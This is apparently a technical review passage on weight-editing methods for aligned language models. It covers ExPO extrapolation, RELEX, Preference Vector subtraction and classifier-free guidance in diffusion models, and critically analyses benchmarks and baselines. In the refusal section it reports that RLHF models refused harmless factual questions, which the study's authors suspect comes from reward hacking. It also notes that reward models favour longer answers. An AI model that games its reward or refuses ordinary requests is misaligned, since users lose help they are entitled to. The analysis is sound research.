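θ_ExPO = θ+ + α(θ+ − θ0).

ExPO is a one-sided edit with a coefficient of 1 + α, so α = 0.3 in ExPO corresponds to a coefficient of 1.3 in the notation of the earlier sections. It needs no further training and produces a single model of the same size.

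The justification is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance. Let Q(θ) be the quality of a model's answers as people would judge them, and let Δ = θ+ − θ0. For small changes,

Q(θ0 + γΔ) ≈ Q(θ0) + γ · (∇Q(θ0) · Δ),

where ∇Q(θ0) is the gradient of quality at the SFT model. Setting γ = 1 gives the preference-trained model, so the term in brackets must be about Q(θ+) − Q(θ0), the improvement from training. Setting γ = 1 + α then gives

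Q(θ_ExPO) ≈ Q(θ+) + α · (Q(θ+) − Q(θ0)).

If training raised quality by 1 point, α = 0.5 should add another half a point.

Zheng and colleagues checked the approximation by interpolating between the two models, with γ running from 0 to 1. For several public DPO and RLHF models, reward scores rose steadily as γ increased. This supports the approximation up to θ+ but is only indirect evidence about what happens beyond it, because quality could peak just past θ+.

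Extrapolation eventually stops helping, because the terms that the linear approximation leaves out grow at least with the square of the step and come to outweigh the gain. Zheng and colleagues expected some room to extrapolate because preference training usually makes only small changes to the weights. In Zephyr, a public model with 7 billion weights, SFT had moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did afterwards. When the team extrapolated from a pre-trained model through its SFT version, the result was usually no better and sometimes collapsed, for instance by failing to end its responses. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) nevertheless reports gains from extrapolating SFT models, so whether a step is too long does not depend on the training stage alone.

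ExPO also failed on Storm-7B, a model from three rounds of iterative DPO. The model collapsed at α = 0.1, probably because it had overfitted to the reward model used in training. The argument for ExPO also relies on the gradient at the SFT model rather than at θ+. ExPO can help only when preference training has stopped short of the best point on the line, because any step beyond that point lowers quality.

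ExPO may approximate DPO with a weaker penalty for drift from the reference model. In DPO's formula for the best policy, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is the reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. If moving the weights 1 + α times as far from the reference model also multiplied the log-ratios by 1 + α, the edited model would be the best policy for a smaller coefficient, β/(1 + α). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, that is about 0.067. DPO with a smaller β is therefore an obvious baseline for ExPO.

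### DPO on a fifth of the data

The main experiment repeated Zephyr's DPO training on UltraFeedback but stopped after 10%, 20% or 40% of the steps. Full training is a single pass over the data, so the shorter runs also used less data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average reward-model scores on the same instructions. The predicted scores come from putting the measured ones into the first-order formula. The SFT model had a win rate of 8.7% and a reward of 3.42.

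| Share of DPO training | Best α | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO + ExPO | Reward, DPO | Predicted reward, DPO + ExPO | Measured reward, DPO + ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 3.97 | 8.37 | 6.57 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 4.70 | 7.90 | 6.95 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 5.77 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 6.16 | 6.98 | 6.52 |

With 20% of the data, DPO plus ExPO reached 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for DPO on all the data and 20.2% when ExPO was added to that. Training on all the data took about 12 GPU-hours. Training on 20% took about 2.5, and the search for α added half an hour.

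The formula always predicts the direction of the change in reward correctly but overestimates its size. At 20% of training, the reward rose by 2.25 instead of the predicted 3.20. At 100%, it rose by less than half the predicted amount.

The lead of 21.3% over 17.3% is encouraging but not conclusive. If each AlpacaEval verdict were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a gap of 4 points would be about two standard errors of the difference. The gap of 1.1 points between the two ExPO models could easily be chance. The win rates with ExPO also go up, down and up again as training gets longer, which suggests that some luck contributed to the result at 20% of training.

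To test whether ExPO simply makes up for a learning rate that was too low, Zheng and colleagues retrained the 20% model with higher learning rates or more passes over the data, then scored the results on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The default model scored 4.37. Doubling the learning rate gave 5.20, quadrupling it gave 5.33, and a second pass gave 4.93. Applying ExPO to the default model gave 6.08. The comparison slightly favours ExPO, because the researchers had chosen α on the same prompts. They also did not vary β, so the most obvious DPO baseline is missing.

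### Tuning α, and longer answers

Zheng and colleagues chose α by trying a few values and keeping the one with the highest average score from an open reward model. For the 20% model they tried 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, at about five minutes each. Choosing among five candidates optimises against the reward model far less than thousands of PPO updates do, so severe over-optimisation is unlikely.

The search for α still has to be careful, because the best value can be close to a harmful one. For the 20% model, α = 2.5 was best and α = 4 was worse than no extrapolation. For the 40% model, 0.5 was best and 0.6 was worse than plain DPO. When α was too large, responses became gibberish or did not end.

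The best α mostly depended on how far training had already gone. With AdaGrad, which learned slowly in this set-up, the 20% model scored only 3.42 on the held-out prompts, but ExPO with α = 15 raised it to 6.25. With RMSprop, which learned faster, the model started at 4.88 and ExPO raised it only to 5.08, so a better DPO model did not necessarily give a better result after ExPO.

ExPO also amplifies whatever else the model learned from DPO, including a preference for longer responses. In UltraFeedback, preferred responses average 319 tokens and dispreferred ones 277. The 20% model's responses averaged 294 tokens before ExPO and 567 afterwards. They were far longer than the preferred examples, much as another model wrote 81 bold headings after training on examples with three. ExPO raised the 20% model's raw win rate by 14.2 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 8.4.

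Zheng and colleagues sorted the preference pairs so that training began with those in which the preferred response was longest relative to the rejected one. After 10% of training, the responses of this length-biased model averaged 770 tokens, and its reward was 4.62, compared with 3.59 for a model trained on randomly ordered pairs. ExPO raised the biased model's reward only to 4.69 but the other model's to 5.82. After 40% of training on the sorted pairs, ExPO gave no improvement.

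Zheng and colleagues conclude that biased data shifts the weight change away from the direction that improves real quality. They suspect that longer training does the same, which could explain why full DPO gained less from ExPO. The biased model's higher initial reward suggests that the reward model also gives longer responses higher scores. If so, using those scores to choose α will tend to give a larger step than people would want.

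### Twelve existing models

The researchers then applied ExPO to twelve public models with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights, choosing α from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Every model improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled gains ranged from 0.3 points for the smallest model to 4.5 points for Tülu 2 70B, which rose from 21.2% to 25.7%. The table shows the average gain for each training method.

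| Original training | Models | Average raw gain | Average length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 5 | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Iterative DPO | 2 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Online RLHF | 5 | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |

Many of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but noise doesn't explain why all twelve results improved. The length correction removes about half of the average raw gain, and it reduces the gains of the models trained with RLHF the most. For example, it cuts InternLM2 20B's gain from 10.1 points to 2.4.

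On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.37. For seven of the twelve models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a wider search might have found larger gains.

These results show that many released models had not reached the best point along the direction in which training had moved their weights, though better-tuned training might have reached it too. They do not show that ExPO is better than DPO or RLHF, since every edited model had already been trained with one of them. Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to checkpoints from seven other preference-training methods, each used on two starting models and carefully tuned by the checkpoints' developers. ExPO raised the reward in 13 of 14 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.71, but the scores again came from the prompts used to choose α.

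Preference scores also don't show the losses ExPO can cause in other abilities. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, ExPO usually amplified the gains and losses from preference training. In the Zephyr experiments, DPO had raised truthfulness scores and lowered school mathematics scores, and ExPO moved both further in the same direction. The effect was usually smaller for the twelve public models, whose α values were at most 0.5.

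### Later tests of extrapolation

*PEO* (2025) extends the idea to two goals, extrapolating from policies trained separately with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. For both Llama models tested, the best extrapolation weights were 0.75 and 0.50, in a search of values up to 2.0.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tested ExPO on RLVR for mathematics, which uses no preference pairs. They stopped reinforcement learning after 15% to 20% of its usual steps and predicted the fully trained model with several methods, including ExPO and their own method, RELEX, which uses all the saved checkpoints instead of two. For each weight matrix, RELEX finds the main direction of change, fits a straight line to the progress along it and extends that line. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

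| Model | Untrained | ExPO | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 88.5 |

ExPO scored about 3 to 4 points below full training each time, so it did not repeat its success over full DPO. Part of the shortfall may come from the step length. Another method that extends a straight line between two checkpoints scored 70.4, 82.8 and 87.2. Wei and colleagues attribute RELEX's advantage to noise. The difference between two checkpoints includes random changes from individual training steps, and extrapolation multiplies these along with the useful changes.

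In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why extrapolation works after reinforcement learning. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path through training and measured the fit by R², where 1 is perfect. During reinforcement learning, over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. For SFT on the same starting model, the values centred on about 0.4, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' failures with SFT models.

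Wang and colleagues' explanation differs from the one behind ExPO, which relies on the changes being small. Paths stayed straight even with a learning rate ten times higher, so small changes cannot be the main cause. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward is so noisy that the details of individual answers cancel out, and only frequent patterns accumulate in a steady direction. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers instead and may not produce such straight paths.

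Extrapolating along a straight path also does not guarantee that the model keeps improving. When Wei and colleagues fitted RELEX to the first 50 steps of Qwen3-8B's training, the models it predicted for steps 500, 750 and 1,000 scored 84.7, 57.4 and 22.7 on MATH, respectively. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by alternating extrapolation with stretches of real training. Their method matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning about six times faster.

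## Preference Vector: subtracting a model trained on reversed preferences

Preference Vector edits a model's weights using only DPO runs. For each preference, Liang and colleagues use DPO to train one copy of the model on preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. They do this for helpfulness and for harmlessness and add both differences to the starting model. The edited model was more helpful than models trained with RLHF or with two DPO-based methods, but RLHF usually produced a more harmless model.

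The method uses DPO, and two of its four baselines are based on it. The experiments therefore compare ways of using DPO on two conflicting goals, and cannot show that weight editing replaces DPO.

### From four DPO runs to one edited model

The data come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 73,900 training examples. Each has a prompt and two responses, with one label for the more helpful response, another for the more harmless one, and a mark of safe or unsafe on each response. Liang and colleagues first fine-tune a base model on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and responses. The result is θ0, which is also the reference model for DPO. They then run DPO four times from θ0, towards helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful responses. The two preference vectors are

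φ_help = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful and φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful,

and the edited model is

θ0 + η_help · φ_help + η_harmless · φ_harmless.

Both coefficients are 1 in the main experiments, and anyone can change them later without more training.

Swapping the labels adds no information, since both copies learn from the same judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it has the same effect as changing the sign of the reward. The best policies for the two DPO runs are therefore

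π₊ ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β) and π₋ ∝ π_ref · e^(−r/β).

The logarithm of π₊/π₋ is 2r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding η times that logarithm to the reference model's log-probabilities gives the optimal policy for DPO with coefficient β/(2η). In the sky example, with rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 1, ordinary DPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.73 and reversed DPO gives it 0.27. Combining the two with η = 1 gives 0.88, the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.5.

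If training reached these ideal policies, and if adding weights were the same as adding log-probabilities, subtracting the reversed copy would have the same effect as halving β but would require training a second model. Neither condition holds exactly in a real network, so subtraction could still help by cancelling changes that both copies share. However, the comparison needs DPO with a smaller β as a baseline, which is also missing from the ExPO experiments.

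### BFPO, DPO-safe-first and the RLHF baselines

The two RLHF baselines are Safe-RLHF, which maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm, and a rewarded soup, which averages the weights of two PPO models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Liang and colleagues averaged the two models equally and did not try other ratios.

DPO-safe-first is the paper's own simple baseline. It merges the helpfulness and harmlessness labels into one set. If both responses are safe, the more helpful one becomes the preferred response. Otherwise, the more harmless one does. DPO then runs once on the merged labels.

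The other DPO-based baseline, BFPO, comes from Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*. It gives every pair a number that depends on which responses are safe:

label = 1.5 · S(more helpful) − 0.5 · S(less helpful) − α,

where S is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Let h be the policy's log-ratio for the more helpful response minus its log-ratio for the less helpful one. The original method minimises the square of h − label/τ, where τ plays the part of β. A positive label trains the model towards the more helpful response and a negative one trains it away.

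Liang and colleagues replaced this squared loss with a DPO loss whose β is τ/(2 · label), for a closer comparison with their own method. This also changes how strongly training pushes on h for each kind of pair. The table gives the relative strength of that push at the start of training, using α = 0.5 as Zhang and colleagues did.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label | Push, original loss | Push, rewritten loss |
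|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The original loss gives the most weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which teach safety most directly. The rewritten loss initially gives the most weight to the other pairs.

This may be one reason why BFPO did so much worse as a baseline than in its original tests. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with BFPO, and a safety classifier marked 95.2% of its responses to harmful prompts as harmless. In Liang's comparison, BFPO on the same base model had the lowest harmlessness scores of all five methods. The two studies used different tests, and Zhang and colleagues also used 30,000 general helpfulness pairs and balanced the two kinds of data in every batch. So BFPO's low scores in Liang's comparison are weak evidence against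 the original method.

### Results on three base models

Liang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. In the table, the reward model scores helpfulness, and the sign of the cost model's score is reversed so that higher means more harmless. GPT-4o rated answers to 900 prompts for each goal on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Method | Helpful, reward model | Harmless, cost model | Helpful, GPT-4o | Harmless, GPT-4o |
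|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rewarded soup | 0.456 | 4.757 | 5.552 | 8.646 |
| | Safe-RLHF | 0.936 | 5.041 | 5.360 | 7.483 |
| | BFPO | 1.010 | −1.582 | 5.243 | 5.662 |
| | DPO-safe-first | 0.893 | −0.168 | 5.343 | 6.368 |
| | Preference Vector | 1.385 | 3.585 | 5.637 | 7.892 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewarded soup | 1.814 | 5.573 | 5.810 | 8.604 |
| | Safe-RLHF | 1.577 | 5.444 | 5.936 | 8.436 |
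| | BFPO | 0.739 | −1.594 | 5.416 | 5.938 |
| | DPO-safe-first | 0.718 | −0.445 | 5.598 | 6.530 |
| | Preference Vector | 2.003 | 3.250 | 6.092 | 8.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewarded soup | −1.805 | 2.900 | 4.897 | 8.697 |
| | Safe-RLHF | −3.688 | 1.692 | 3.402 | 8.467 |
| | BFPO | 0.445 | −1.517 | 4.732 | 5.888 |
| | DPO-safe-first | 0.381 | −0.472 | 4.898 | 6.306 |
| | Preference Vector | 1.342 | 2.465 | 4.968 | 7.361 |

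Preference Vector has the highest helpfulness score in all six comparisons, and in each it beats both DPO-based baselines on harmlessness by a wide margin.

RLHF does better on harmlessness. The rewarded soup beats Preference Vector on all three base models, as measured by both the cost model and GPT-4o. Safe-RLHF beats Preference Vector on both measures for Llama-3.1-8B, but the two measures give opposite rankings for the other two base models.

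On Llama-3.1-8B, Preference Vector scores 0.19 higher than the rewarded soup on helpfulness but 2.32 lower on harmlessness. If those gaps were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give Preference Vector a 55% chance of having the more helpful answer and the soup a 91% chance of having the more harmless one.

On Mistral, both RLHF baselines have negative helpfulness scores, far below those of the DPO-based methods. Liang and colleagues list a single set of PPO settings and report no separate tuning for Mistral, so Preference Vector's helpfulness lead over RLHF on this model may be due more to a poor PPO run than to the edit.

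They also used Perspective API, Google's tool for detecting toxic text. It rated the RLHF models as the most toxic of the five on both Llama models. On the 8-billion-weight version, the soup scored 0.066, Safe-RLHF 0.069 and Preference Vector 0.047. Instructions for a crime can be harmful without containing toxic language, so these scores do not outweigh the other harmlessness scores.

The reward and cost models used for scoring were trained on the same data as all five methods. This probably helps the RLHF baselines most, since PPO directly maximises the score of a reward model trained on those data. GPT-4o is a more independent scorer, but it was given its own answer to each prompt as a standard before rating the model's answer, which could favour models that write like GPT-4o.

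The ranking on harmlessness also changed between versions of Liang and colleagues' study. In the first version, from April 2025, GPT-4 scored Preference Vector at 8.68 for harmlessness on Llama-3.2-3B and the soup at 8.52. In the March 2026 version, GPT-4o scored Preference Vector at 7.89 and the soup at 8.65. The reward-model and cost-model scores were identical in both versions, so the change probably came from the evaluation rather than the models.

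### Refusals, training time and human rankings

A model can become more harmless by refusing everything, so Liang and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests. They used the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). The table shows the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B and the training time on eight H100 GPUs.

| Method | Average refusal score | Hours |
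|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.189 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.212 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.065 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.067 | 1 |
| Preference Vector | 0.101 | 4 |

Preference Vector refused about half as often as the RLHF models but about 50% more often than the DPO-based baselines. It also fell between the two groups on harmlessness, so part of the difference between the methods may be a choice of how cautious to make the model. Liang and colleagues plausibly attribute the RLHF models' refusals to reward hacking, but they did not test this.

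Llama-3.1-8B was also the model on which Preference Vector performed best. Its average was 0.164 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.263 on Mistral. Liang and colleagues do not give the baselines' refusal scores for those two models, so the advantage over RLHF may not hold for them.

Training times follow a similar pattern. Preference Vector took about a fifth of Safe-RLHF's time and an eighth of a rewarded soup's, but four times as long as a DPO baseline because it needs four DPO runs. Liang and colleagues argue that the extra time is worthwhile when users want different balances, since BFPO and DPO-safe-first need a new run for each one. This is an advantage over those two baselines, but a rewarded soup is just as adjustable after training, and so is a sum of two ordinary DPO task vectors, which needs only two runs.

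For the human evaluation, volunteers ranked answers from four methods without knowing which model had produced each one. The volunteers were computer science and engineering students with machine learning experience. Each goal had 50 questions, and more than three volunteers ranked the answers to each question. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons with the other three methods' answers in which its own answer ranked higher, so the average across the four methods is 50%.

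| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Preference Vector | 77.5% | 52.2% |

The strongest evidence for Preference Vector is its 25-point lead on helpfulness, which is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The gaps of 3 and 6 points on harmlessness could easily be chance. The human test did not include DPO-safe-first.

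Liang and colleagues do not state which base model produced the answers that the volunteers judged. The volunteers' helpfulness ranking matches the reward model's only for Mistral, where both RLHF baselines had done very badly. If the answers came from Mistral, the human test would not show that people prefer the edited model to a well-trained RLHF model.

### Changing the strength and adding preferences

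Liang and colleagues varied both coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 to test how well users could adjust the edit. The scores changed fairly smoothly, and negative coefficients reversed the behaviour. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, in that increasing one vector's coefficient did not always improve the other goal.

The two vectors conflict less than one might expect from their goals. On Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity is 0.396, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). A pair of responses pushes the vectors apart when the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mark different responses as better, as when one response answers a criminal request in detail and the other refuses. Pairs in which one response is better on both counts push the vectors together. The positive cosine suggests that these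 pairs have the stronger effect in this dataset.

When both coefficients were varied together, the combined scores peaked near 1, the default. The paper's first version gave the best range as 1 to 1.5, so the peak's location is not very precise. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, held up over a reasonable range of coefficients. This is a narrow check on general ability, because preference training can substantially change results in mathematics and instruction-following.

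The edit can also add new preferences. Liang and colleagues trained two more vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, one for emotionally supportive counselling and one for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. Separate reward models scored each preference.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ0) | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
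| Helpful, harmless, counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpful, harmless, honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score is above the starting model's. But helpfulness and harmlessness are each about a quarter lower than with two vectors, and honesty improves less than it does without the counselling vector. Adding the counselling vector without the honesty vector leaves the model less honest than θ0. A measure of interference, which increases with the overlap between the vectors' main directions, rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

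How much scores drop depends on which preferences are combined. In the first version, the fourth preference was for the model to present itself openly as an AI, rather than for honesty, and adding all four vectors raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.61 but lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 3.16. Neither version compares the four-vector model with one trained by DPO on all four datasets, so it is unclear whether the drops come from adding weights or from the preferences themselves.

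### Vectors built with PPO, and agreement across seeds

The subtraction also works with other training methods. Liang and colleagues replaced the four DPO runs with four PPO runs and built the vectors the same way.

| Base model | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, PPO | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, PPO | Refusal, DPO | Refusal, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.385 | 1.888 | 3.585 | 5.475 | 0.164 | 0.707 |
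| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.003 | 2.474 | 3.250 | 5.926 | 0.101 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.342 | 0.317 | 2.465 | 3.110 | 0.263 | 0.825 |

On both Llama models, the PPO-built edit had the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores of any method in the study, but it also had an average refusal score of about 0.7 on ordinary factual questions. A model that refuses most harmless questions is not helpful, so the reward model's helpfulness score can fail to reflect a serious fault. This weakens every comparison based on that score, including those that favour the DPO-built vectors.

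The PPO-built vectors were also unstable. Liang and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B copies with three random seeds and calculated the average cosine similarity between vectors from different seeds.

| Weight change | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| θ_helpful − θ0 | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| θ_unhelpful − θ0 | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful | 0.999 | 0.257 |

Each PPO copy changed in much the same way across seeds, but the difference between the two copies varied a lot from seed to seed. This can happen if both copies moved mostly in the same direction, because subtracting one from the other then removes most of what the seeds have in common and leaves the noise.

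The cosine c between the two copies' changes is roughly 0.86, assuming that each change has length 1 and that the noise in the two copies is unrelated. A similarity of 0.925 between seeds means that 0.075 of the squared length is noise, and 0.874 means 0.126, so the difference between the changes contains about 0.20 of noise. These differences have a similarity of only 0.257 between seeds, so noise makes up about 74% of their squared length, which must therefore be about 0.27. The squared length also equals 2 − 2c, which gives the estimate for c.

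Training with PPO towards helpful answers would then have changed the weights in largely the same way as training towards unhelpful ones. One possible cause is that the PPO runs add the same loss on ordinary text for both copies of the model. Liang and colleagues instead suggest sensitivity to noise in the reward, and both explanations could be true.

Another weakness of the study is that most of its results come from single training runs. This matters less for DPO because its seeds agreed closely, so another seed would have produced almost the same vector and probably a similar edited model. The same can't be assumed for the RLHF baselines, since the PPO runs varied more. Liang and colleagues also did not vary the datasets or training settings, so the agreement between DPO seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on those choices.

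### Whether the reversed copy helps or only lengthens the step

To find out whether the reversed copies are necessary, Liang and colleagues removed them. The positive-only edit adds just the two ordinary DPO task vectors:

θ0 + (θ_helpful − θ0) + (θ_harmless − θ0).

It scored lower than the full edit on both goals for all three base models. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the weight changes in the helpful and unhelpful copies, and how much longer the difference between those changes is than either change alone.

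| Base model | Positive-only: helpful, harmless | Full edit: helpful, harmless | Cosine | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.370, 1.968 | 1.385, 3.585 | −0.652 | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.454, 1.265 | 2.003, 3.250 | −0.711 | 1.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.778, 1.233 | 1.342, 2.465 | −0.496 | 1.73 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the copies trained in opposite directions contain different information and that combining them works better than using only the positive ones. The cosines support the first conclusion, since exact opposites would give −1. The second does not follow, because the full edit also moves the weights much further.

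The length comes from a short calculation. Let a be the change in the helpful copy and b the change in the unhelpful one, both measured from θ0. The two-sided vector is a − b, and its squared length is

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 · a·b.

If a and b both have length 1, a·b equals their cosine, which is −0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. The squared length of a − b is then 2 + 1.422 = 3.422, so its length is about 1.85. For the harmlessness vector, the cosine is −0.677 and the length is about 1.83. Liang and colleagues report only the cosines, so equal lengths are an assumption, but a reasonable one for two DPO runs with the same settings on the same pairs.

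The two-sided edit, a − b, is mostly a longer step in nearly the same direction as the positive copy, a. Its component along a has length 1 + 0.711 = 1.711, and its component at right angles to a has length 0.703, so the angle between a − b and a is only about 22 degrees. ExPO showed that a longer step from a single DPO model can improve preference scores without any reversed copy.

Both edits in the ablation used coefficients of 1, with no adjustment for length, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of direction from that of distance. The sweep included coefficients of 0.5 for both vectors, which make each two-sided step about 0.93 times as long as the positive-only one. Liang and colleagues did not compare these steps of similar length.

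For Llama-3.2-3B, the only model whose starting scores the paper reports, the positive-only edit raised helpfulness by 1.12 and harmlessness by 4.24. The full edit raised them by 1.14 and 5.86, which is 1.01 and 1.38 times as much, but its step was about 1.8 times as long, so it gained less per unit of distance on both goals. Diminishing returns along a single direction, as in the ExPO experiments, would produce the same pattern. The extra distance could therefore account for the whole improvement, although this does not prove that it did.

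Subtraction may still have a benefit of its own. When a and b have equal lengths, a is the sum of (a − b)/2, which subtraction keeps, and (a + b)/2, which it cancels. The cancelled part is about 14% of the squared length of a for Llama-3.1-8B and about 25% for Mistral. Some of it could come from likelihood displacement. If both DPO runs made both responses in each pair less likely, their weight changes might share a component that does this, and subtraction would remove it. Liang and colleagues did not measure those probabilities. They also measured general knowledge only for the full edit, so it is unknown whether the cancelled part was harmful.

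### The missing DPO baselines

Several effects contribute to the gap between Preference Vector and the two DPO baselines. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmlessness score rises from −0.445 for DPO-safe-first to 1.265 for the positive-only edit and 3.250 for the full one. The positive-only edit, which doesn't use a model trained on reversed preferences, therefore accounts for almost half of the improvement in harmlessness. It accounts for more than half of the improvement in helpfulness. But this edit adds the full weight changes from two DPO runs, so it too may gain from moving the weights further than a single run does.

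The comparison omits plain DPO. Liang and colleagues trained two ordinary DPO models, θ_helpful and θ_harmless, but do not report their individual scores. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that θ_harmless could be a strong baseline for harmlessness. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF alone, 96.9% of its responses to harmful prompts were harmless, slightly more than with BFPO, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 4.3%, compared with 13.3% for BFPO. Individual scores for θ_helpful and θ_harmless would show how much helpfulness and harmlessness the combined edit loses.

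*PEO*, which extrapolates without reversed copies, includes these baselines in a similar setting. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on the AlpacaEval prompts, scored by a reward model and a cost model. A lower cost means a less harmful answer.

| Model | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | −10.18 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 3.70 | −11.12 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 2.21 | −11.24 |
| DPO on pairs where one response is better on both | 3.21 | −11.13 |
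| Average of the first two DPO models | 2.83 | −11.02 |
| PEO | 12.06 | −12.24 |

PEO used only copies trained towards preferred responses, yet it outperformed every DPO model on both goals. Its helpfulness gain over SFT is more than three times that of the best DPO model, which is large enough to make over-optimisation a concern. The scoring models came with the training dataset, so they are not an independent check. The result still shows that extrapolation alone can produce large gains on the kind of scores that Liang and colleagues use.

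An extrapolated DPO-safe-first model would be an alternative to Preference Vector that needs one DPO run instead of four. According to Zheng and colleagues, one GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough to search for α with a model of 7 billion weights. The most direct test of subtraction needs no training. It would multiply both task vectors in the positive-only edit by about 1.85, or by the best value from a sweep as wide as the one for η, and compare the result with the full edit on GPT-4o's ratings and on refusals.

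## Image models trained separately on preferred and dispreferred pictures

Researchers have also tried subtraction on image generators. They train one copy of a model towards pictures that people preferred and another towards pictures that people rejected. Usually they keep both copies and subtract one's predictions from the other's while generating each picture. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, also subtracted the copies' weights, which gives a two-sided edit. Averaged over six automatic scores, the edited model beat the base model in 69.7% of comparisons, while a model trained with DPO beat the base model in 66.3%. A one-sided edit of a DPO model reached 76.9%.

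### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The image generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel trained such a model by taking a real picture x₀ and mixing in noise ε:

x_t = √s · x₀ + √(1 − s) · ε.

The number s depends on the step t. It falls from almost 1, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0, where nearly everything is noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error:

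loss = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

If a pixel's value is 0.8, s is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicted noise of 0.4, the squared error would be 0.01.

To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but newer samplers need about 50. Text-to-image models also take a prompt, c. The two models in this section are Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), with about 0.9 billion weights, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with about 2.6 billion.

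The predicted noise is the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, apart from a scale factor. Removing it therefore moves the picture towards more probable ones. Adding two models' predictions roughly corresponds to multiplying their probabilities, and subtracting one prediction from the other roughly corresponds to dividing them.

### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image models usually need help to follow a prompt closely. The standard technique comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who trained one network both with and without the conditioning information by randomly leaving it out. At every step, the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

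guided prediction = ε(x_t) + g · ( ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t) ).

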